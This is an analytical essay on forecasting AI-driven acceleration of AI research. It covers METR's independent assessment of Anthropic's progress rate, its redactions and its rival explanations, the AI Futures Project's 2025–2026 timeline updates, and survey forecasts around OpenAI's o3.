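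Greenblatt's formula for converting staff speed-ups into AI progress shows what METR's central estimate would imply. He assumes that if employees work L times as fast while the computing power for experiments stays the same, research progresses L^0.55 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so

speed-up of AI progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

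| Staff speed-up L | Origin of the figure | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.2 |
| 2 | Kwa's lower bound, July | 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview, April | 1.8 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, October | 2.9 |

A speed-up of 1.7 requires employees to be almost four times as productive. This result depends heavily on the exponent, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Employees would need to be about 11 times as productive at 0.3 and about 3 times as productive at 0.7.

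Greenblatt had also said in April that, given a true fourfold uplift, his median time until AI contributes more to AI R&D than all the humans in the field would fall from five years to perhaps two and a half. A fourfold uplift in October should move him less, because he would have expected some growth by then. Still, stating the size of the update beforehand makes it harder to explain the evidence away later.

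Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters who changed their minds in November should have believed months earlier what the companies said about their own progress. If METR's central estimate is right, the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff in April was closer to the October value than Greenblatt's 1.55. But a forecaster who kept relying on the staff's figures would have used 12 by October, which the formula converts to a speed-up of 2.9, close to the upper end of METR's range.

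## A targeted investigation: METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had objected to Anthropic's use of staff surveys well before the October polls. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of how the company's February risk report addressed the risk of AI automating AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the argument overlooked how AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. METR kept both criticisms in an updated version of the review, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

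METR's staff began work at Anthropic three months later, on 12 August, and continued until 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it down. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

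### Access and findings

The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, records of gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

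The main findings were:

| Question | METR's answer | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast has the AECI grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How fast are models improving on well-specified tasks? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Substantial; other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 |
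| Will a bottleneck stop progress in the next 12 months? | No significant one seen in algorithms, data or computing power | METR's view changed several times, and it is not confident |

Only the AECI estimate comes from a statistical fit. The other three are judgements, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

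The bottleneck finding is the weakest because how much it should change a forecast depends on how likely METR was to notice a bottleneck if there was one. Suppose a forecaster thought a serious bottleneck was 50% likely and gave METR a 60% chance of spotting it if it existed. When METR reports seeing none, the forecaster's probability falls to 29%. If METR had only a 30% chance of spotting it, the probability falls only to 41%.

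### Measuring a change of pace with a few models

The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic joins its own results to Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. To look for acceleration, the company plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after it. The result is the ratio of the slopes:

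acceleration = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

One company releases few major models in a year, so the later slope can be quite uncertain. If individual models scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is σ / √Σ(t − t̄)², where t is each model's date and t̄ is the average date. Having more models, or models spread over a longer period, makes the sum larger and the error smaller. Models near the ends of the period add the most to the sum.

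The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose Anthropic gained exactly 10 points a year before the break and 19 afterwards, and that models scatter around the line by 2 points. A forecaster outside the company has three public models, and an investigator inside it has two newer ones as well:

| Models, by months after the break | 95% range for the later slope | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
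| 0, 4 and 8 | 10.7 to 27.3 points a year | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| 0, 4, 8, 10 and 12 | 14.1 to 23.9 points a year | 1.4 to 2.4 |

An outsider with only the public models can barely tell that anything has changed. METR also had three recent unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. These three models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks someone with only the public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

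Because such models come at the end of the period, errors in their scores have a large effect on the estimated acceleration. If the last of the five models in the example scored 3 points too high, the estimate would be 2.1 instead of 1.9. Inconsistent dating can also distort the estimate. Suppose a forecaster dates public models by their release but unreleased ones by the end of training, and release normally follows two months after training. The last two models then appear two months too early, and the estimated acceleration rises from 1.9 to 2.2 without any real change.

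The slope before the break matters just as much. If the true earlier rate were 13.6 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration in the example would be 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would be a reason to prefer 1.9. Across all the analyses METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the uncertainty about method.

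Fitting one line to the past year also gives only that year's average pace. If the pace rose steadily from its old level and averaged 1.9 times that level, it would have reached 2.8 times by October 2026. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, lists signs of a recent further rise as one reason METR may have underestimated the acceleration. It also lists reasons METR may have overestimated it, such as the AECI's focus on tasks whose results are easy to check.

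### What Anthropic had already made public

Most of the signs of acceleration were public before METR's report:

- In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the eightfold rise in code output since 2021 to 2024, and called it almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain.
- In August, Anthropic's new risk report described its AI research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.
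- On 17 September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August, with Anthropic's own models doing the rating.
- In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that accompanies a new model) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave about 1.7.
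- In early November, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Only the system cards measured how fast the models were improving. The code figure measures output, so the size of the gain depends on how useful the extra code is. Kwa (2026) calculated an uplift above 2 by assuming that each line was as good as before, an assumption that Anthropic's caveat calls into question. He presented the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it.

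The index is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else went on at its old pace, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. For research to be twice as fast, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast, presumably because AI assists people with it. The index therefore can't establish a doubling, though its rise from under 1% to 26% in six months was a good reason to look for one.

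The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are weak evidence of a rising trend. The first was a lower bound, so the true value may already have been higher in September. The last two come largely from the same models, with a few unreleased ones added. A forecaster who treated all three as separate measurements would count the same evidence more than once.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August risk report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but the company thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions are consistent with 1.97, but a reader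 of the public version could easily have assumed something like 1.5.

### How much the outside check should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster expects Anthropic, at its old pace, to take 24 months to reach a certain level of capability. At 1.7 times that pace it would take 14.1 months, and at 1.9 times it would take 12.6. METR's higher number brings the date forward by only about six weeks. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 18.5 to 8 months.

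The check should matter more to someone who had distrusted the company's figures. A forecaster who had settled on 1.35, halfway between no acceleration and the 1.7 in the Haiku card, would have expected a wait of 17.8 months. Accepting METR's 1.9 shortens that wait by more than five months.

Anthropic had possible motives for pushing the estimate up or down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome faster progress, but a high estimate would also bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR is funded by donations. According to the German version of its summary, it had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research yields diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. Most of the staff on the project now believe that the pace has roughly doubled. Their change of mind makes it less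 likely that they merely confirmed what they expected, but the data Anthropic gave them could still contain errors.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. According to Mowshowitz, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

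The company said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risks METR worries about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

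Outside forecasters are at a moderate disadvantage in estimating the pace of improvement. They can see the AECI estimate of 1.9, and METR, after examining everything, judged the pace to be about 2, with a slightly wider range. The evidence that outsiders can't see evidently didn't lead METR to a figure far from the public one.

Outsiders lose much more information about the causes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not see the full report. Outsiders must either trust the 80% figure or build their own estimate from much poorer data. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

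Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one, and he wants Congress to subpoena it. He may be right, since competitors would want to know how AI speeds up research. But they would also want details about computing power and new training methods, which could support a different explanation. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without knowing more about that evidence, a forecaster has no good reason to move the 80% up or down, but does have reason to keep a wide range around it.

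### Was AI the cause?

A company that is behind its competitors can temporarily improve faster than they do by adopting existing methods. Anthropic's progress would then speed up even if the best models in the industry kept improving at the same rate. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this, as is Epoch's public index, where the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. METR names an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as a possible source of error.

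But catching up should end when the company reaches the front. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 was only two ECI points behind GPT-6 Astra, and adding the models Anthropic trained around that time raised the estimated acceleration. Catching up may explain part of the change in late 2025, though METR thinks other causes were also important then, but it doesn't explain the pace in October 2026 well. It would be a more plausible explanation if OpenAI's unreleased models turned out to have been much further ahead.

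Money is a more serious rival explanation, and Imas and Garicano's analysis of spending and other inputs supports it. More revenue pays for more computing power, and Todd shows that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

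METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration. The disagreement is over the computing power that companies use for experiments, and Cotra's estimate of the uplift to labour depends on it. She starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Like Greenblatt, she counts larger training runs separately, so algorithmic progress must have become roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress, and computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, the uplift to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times, with great uncertainty.

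Cotra points out that this is close to the twelvefold uplift in the staff polls. The agreement is weak support, because METR gives the polls little weight and Cotra's result would change a lot with different assumptions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, rejects the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed on trend. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, since otherwise they would have ideas they couldn't test. If computing power grows in proportion to the uplift, Cotra's equation no longer requires a square, and an uplift of two to three is enough to double overall progress.

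Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's direct effect on researchers, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The argument depends on whether Anthropic expanded its computing power for experiments this much. Tadepalli infers that it did from the company's incentives. METR saw data on computing power and still arrived at 80%, but the redactions keep outsiders from seeing how it treated experiments. Tadepalli and METR may also mean different things by "due to AI". If Anthropic bought more computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also indirectly responsible for the acceleration that came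 from the added computing power. The distinction matters for forecasts because a shortage of chips or money would slow this part of the acceleration even if the models kept getting better at research. Tadepalli also takes it as a reason to favour rules that restrict computing power for research.

### The company's own threshold

As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

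The numbers are less conclusive. Treating the AECI interval as a lognormal distribution gives a probability of about 40% that the acceleration is above 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the total acceleration would have to be at least 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the pace, and the probability of that is between 15% and 20%. The baseline is also uncertain, because the fastest sustained rate before October 2025 may have been higher than the average rate METR used.

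However, the policy doesn't require AI alone to cause the doubling, and a company meets the first part if it *expects* progress to reach twice the old rate, even if progress hasn't yet reached that rate. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, though Tadepalli's argument about computing power would count against meeting the second part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold by then, a month before the public risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold.

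## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

METR's report led several forecasters to change their published dates within days. The AI Futures Project's case is the best documented, because the group had already explained its earlier changes in some detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, then automates AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all in 2027. The group released a forecasting model in December 2025 and updated it in April, August and November 2026.

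### The model and its milestones

An *Automated Coder* (AC) is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This compares AI alone with people alone, so engineers may still be useful when an AC arrives. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) passes a similar test for research as a whole. The company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

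*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides future AI development into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, and the stage ends when it becomes an Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when AI matches the top human researcher and counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

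The December model estimated when an AC would arrive by extending METR's trend to the time horizon the forecaster thought an AC would need. It expressed this requirement as *effective compute*, which is computing power for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It then simulated how fast effective compute would grow, accounting for limits on chips, money and staff, and for AI's help with research. Each simulation used different parameter values from the forecaster's ranges, so the result was a probability distribution.

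Many of the model's parameters are guesses, and the authors also adjust its output using their own judgement. In December, Eli Lifland moved his AC median from the model's estimate of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that the AC was less than five years away, but he mostly relied on the model.

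The published medians were:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Brendan Halstead made his first forecast in August. Between August and November, Kokotajlo's SAR median came forward by at least a year, and Lifland's by about two years or more. Kokotajlo's change is easy to miss because both of his dates are in 2027, but they are for different milestones.

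In August, the authors also decided that their forecast dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of them had already been assuming this, but their earlier posts were unclear, so the December and April medians may not be strictly comparable with the later ones.

### April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists its reasons, which can be sorted by the four causes of a changed estimate:

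| Cause | Reasons in April |
|---|---|
| New data | Time horizons for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6; annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion from Anthropic's coding agent |
| Revised data | METR's move to a larger set of tasks, version 1.1 |
| Changed model | No significant change |
| Changed judgement | Kokotajlo's 80% horizon requirement for an AC, down from three years to one |

The most influential change was to the assumed doubling time of time horizons. Both forecasters had used 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5, because of METR's revised trend, the new models' results and a fresh look at the existing data.

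A simple extrapolation shows the relative size of these changes. Suppose the best 80% horizon is one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then 12.6 doublings away, which would take 69 months at the old rate. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months cuts 19 months from that, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts another 6. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half, probably because the full model already included accelerating growth, which left less time to cut. Lifland's median moved at least as far, although the update lists no change to his requirement.

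Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways. Its time horizon supported a faster trend, and he lowered the requirement because the model impressed him. Making both changes is legitimate if he was impressed by something the time horizon does not measure, such as the model's usefulness in daily work, but if the time horizon itself impressed him, he counted the same result twice.

The authors also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. They argued that if nobody at these companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is valid, but the effect should be small because some researchers would probably be optimistic whether or not an AC was coming by then.

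### Three ways to set the requirement

By August, the group thought the time horizon had serious weaknesses as a guide to the AC. Nobody knows which horizon an AC requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about how much horizon growth will speed up, and this can greatly change the forecast date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two alternatives, or "anchors", for setting the capability an AC needs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

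Two of the three anchors are coding uplift for software engineers at the leading companies and the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a forecaster can guess what a company's revenue would be when it reaches the AC and convert that to a capability level. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers. Each author chose weights for the three anchors, and uplift got the most weight.

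The uplift method has a simple version. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model assumes exponential growth in the gain, uplift − 1:

months until the AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling of the gain every 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Other values give quite different dates:

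| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Doublings | Months | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now 4, gain doubles every 3.5 months | 2.66 | 9 | May 2027 |

The uplift of 1.2 is the more favourable result from METR's second productivity trial, and METR considers it too low. The uplift of 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey in April. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between the two. It also draws on a private estimate by Greenblatt, who put the uplift for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7.

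The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore doubled 3.6 times, or once every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought growth was slower.

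He argues that staff exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time much unless it has been getting worse. But the result is very sensitive to the first survey, because an uplift of 1.25 is so close to 1. If the true uplift at the time of that survey was 1.5, the gain doubled only 2.6 times.

The full model is more complicated. For example, the gain's doubling time shortens as AI automates more of the work. Kokotajlo's overall AC median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives.

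### Do the three anchors confirm one another?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave basically the same date, "independently", as he put it. He had guessed the parameters before calculating any results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

The anchors are less independent than that suggests. Each sets the capability required for an AC, but the same model calculates when AI will reach it. If the model is wrong about the growth of computing power or about AI's effect on research, all three dates are wrong in the same direction.

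Exponential growth also makes it easier for the estimated dates to agree. The authors expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so tripling the revenue required for an AC delays the date by only seven or eight months. Tripling the required time horizon delays it by about six months if horizons double every 4 months, and raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays it by less than four months. Quite different guesses about these thresholds would still have produced dates within about a year of one another.

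The same person also chose all the parameters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing the values, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

The three AC medians span 26 months, from November 2027 to January 2030, although all three forecasters used the same model and largely the same evidence. The agreement among Kokotajlo's anchors therefore shows mainly that his views are consistent. That agreement would be better evidence if a different person had set the parameters for each anchor without seeing the others' results.

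### Grading reality against a scenario

The group also has a method of updating that doesn't require a model. Forecasters write a detailed scenario and later check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust the remaining dates.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%.

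In the scenario, full coding automation comes around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. If progress runs at a constant fraction p of the scenario's pace, it takes 21/p months. A pace of 65% gives 32 months, or about the end of 2027. In their February post, Lifland and Kokotajlo also warned that computing power and staff would probably grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved the 65% date to mid-2028. In July, they raised the preliminary estimate of the pace to 75%, which gives 28 months, or August 2027, without that adjustment.

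Because the authors fixed the predictions in advance, they can't choose the measures that fit their current opinion, but they still have to decide how to combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. By the same formula, a pace of 58% puts coding automation in April 2028, and 84% puts it in May 2027, almost a year earlier.

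Faster progress also only partly explains the rise from 65%. For the August grading, which gave a range of 70% to 90%, the authors removed old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. SWE-bench Verified was among the slowest of these, so dropping it would have raised the average.

A single pace figure also hides large differences between measures. AI was speeding up research far less than the scenario had predicted, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter has China consolidating its AI projects under state direction, but the authors saw no sign of this. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in August, moving his AC median forward by one month because of it.

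### November 2026

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the most important of the many sources of evidence it cited.

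*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, reproduces METR's estimate that the AECI's growth had risen from about 15 to 29 points a year. Lifland and colleagues needed the part of this acceleration that was due to AI, since the model simulates AI's effect on research. They derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 from METR's estimates that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the August grading had put it behind overall.

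In Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%. The chance was low because the August inputs included a coding uplift of 2, which would reach about 2.5 by November at the growth rate he assumed. Even if all research work sped up that much, overall progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.4 under Greenblatt's formula.

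The December model had forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had lowered its expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it automated all coding. The group said at the time that changes to the model had moved its dates more than new data had. METR's report suggested that this revision had gone too far.

To use the 1.7, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameter ranges but discarded simulations that did not match it. In the remaining simulations, the median SAR date was February 2027. They compared it with several simpler methods:

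| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth of AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth of self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

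February 2027 is probably too early, because filtering on 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the simulations that fit both numbers grow more slowly.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% probability that the speed-up is at least 1.7. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without it, that probability would rise only to 29%. But the authors never fully trusted their model. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought there was a 30% chance that it badly underestimated AI's effect on research, and that if it did, there was a 50% chance of such a speed-up. His overall prior would then have been 18%, and the same evidence would raise it to 68%. The size of a reasonable update therefore depends heavily on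 how much the forecaster doubted the model beforehand.

The new pace alone can explain most of Kokotajlo's move. From 10 November 2026 to the end of 2028 is almost 26 months. At 1.9 times the old pace, the same progress would take 13.5 months, which puts the SAR in late December 2027. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because his August forecast already included some acceleration. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. If that means mid-2030, the same calculation gives October 2028. To reach 2027, he must also have expected further acceleration or decided that AI was closer to an SAR than he had thought.

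### Did the forecasters move too late?

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after METR's report, and was surprised that it surprised so many others. He thinks forecasters should have believed the companies months earlier and expected outside investigators with the same information to reach a similar conclusion. He also mentions that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

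The simple uplift model supports his objection. With the uplift of 4 from Anthropic's survey and the 3.5-month doubling time derived from the surveys, it gives an AC in May 2027, a year earlier than with Kokotajlo's own values. In August, Anthropic's figures therefore already implied very short timelines, but Kokotajlo discounted them, partly out of respect for more sceptical colleagues. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked at the time whether the authors had taken Anthropic's risk report into account, and noted that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

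However, Anthropic didn't publish its index of Claude's share of research or its system card for Opus 5.5 until September, so the AI Futures Project can't have used them in August. The forecasters could have published a revision in October, but the November post doesn't show how far their private views had already moved.

Forecasters had good reasons to wait for an outside check before fully updating their estimates. Developers in METR's first productivity trial had been wrong even about the direction of AI's effect, and Anthropic had an interest in how investors saw its progress. Outsiders also couldn't rule out other causes. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in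 which AI builds better AI.) METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so even well-informed people made the mistake of doubting the companies.

These reasons justify a partial update in September and a larger one in November, but not ignoring the companies' statements until someone confirmed them. Waiting for METR also settled less than it might seem, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who says the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

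All three of the group's updates in 2026 moved towards earlier dates, which is compatible with updating too slowly but doesn't establish it. Nobody should be able to predict which way a well-calibrated forecaster will move next, so a long series of changes in one direction suggests that each was too small. But three unbiased updates would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and the December 2025 change was towards later dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland also share a model and most of their evidence, so their changes aren't independent evidence of slow updating.

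In a later post, Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 not far below 50%, and points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the predicted date a lot. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is fairly small. If he means 45% and the group means 60%, a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would move one estimate to the other.

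The stronger argument that the group overreacted is that the doubling METR measured applies to well-specified tasks, while an SAR also needs research taste. Halstead had mentioned in August that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, but those tasks also had verifiable answers. Naam argues that both METR's chart and forecasts like *AI 2027* overstate what AI can do in real research. If AI's judgement on open-ended problems improves more slowly than its benchmark scores, the coding milestone could still arrive on schedule while the SAR comes years later.

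## Expert surveys and open crowd forecasts

A survey can draw on hundreds of people instead of the AI Futures Project's three, but it takes weeks, and important news may break while it is open. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, collected predictions of AI progress in 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December, partway through the survey.

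### Forecasts before and after o3

One question asked respondents to predict the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The record was 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI then reported about 24% for o3. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this was already above earlier respondents' median prediction for a year later.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI's review of the survey, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the company's announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The announcement had moved the median from roughly 11% to roughly 51%.

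Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), make it easier to judge whether that was too much, because in the formula behind the ECI, the log-odds of a benchmark score rise linearly with capability.

| | Starting score | End of 2025 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 1.8 |
| Forecast after o3 | 24% | about 51% | 1.2 |
| Actual, from OpenAI's score for o3 | 24% | 40.7% | 0.8 |
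| Actual, from Epoch's score for o3 | 18.7% | 40.7% | 1.1 |

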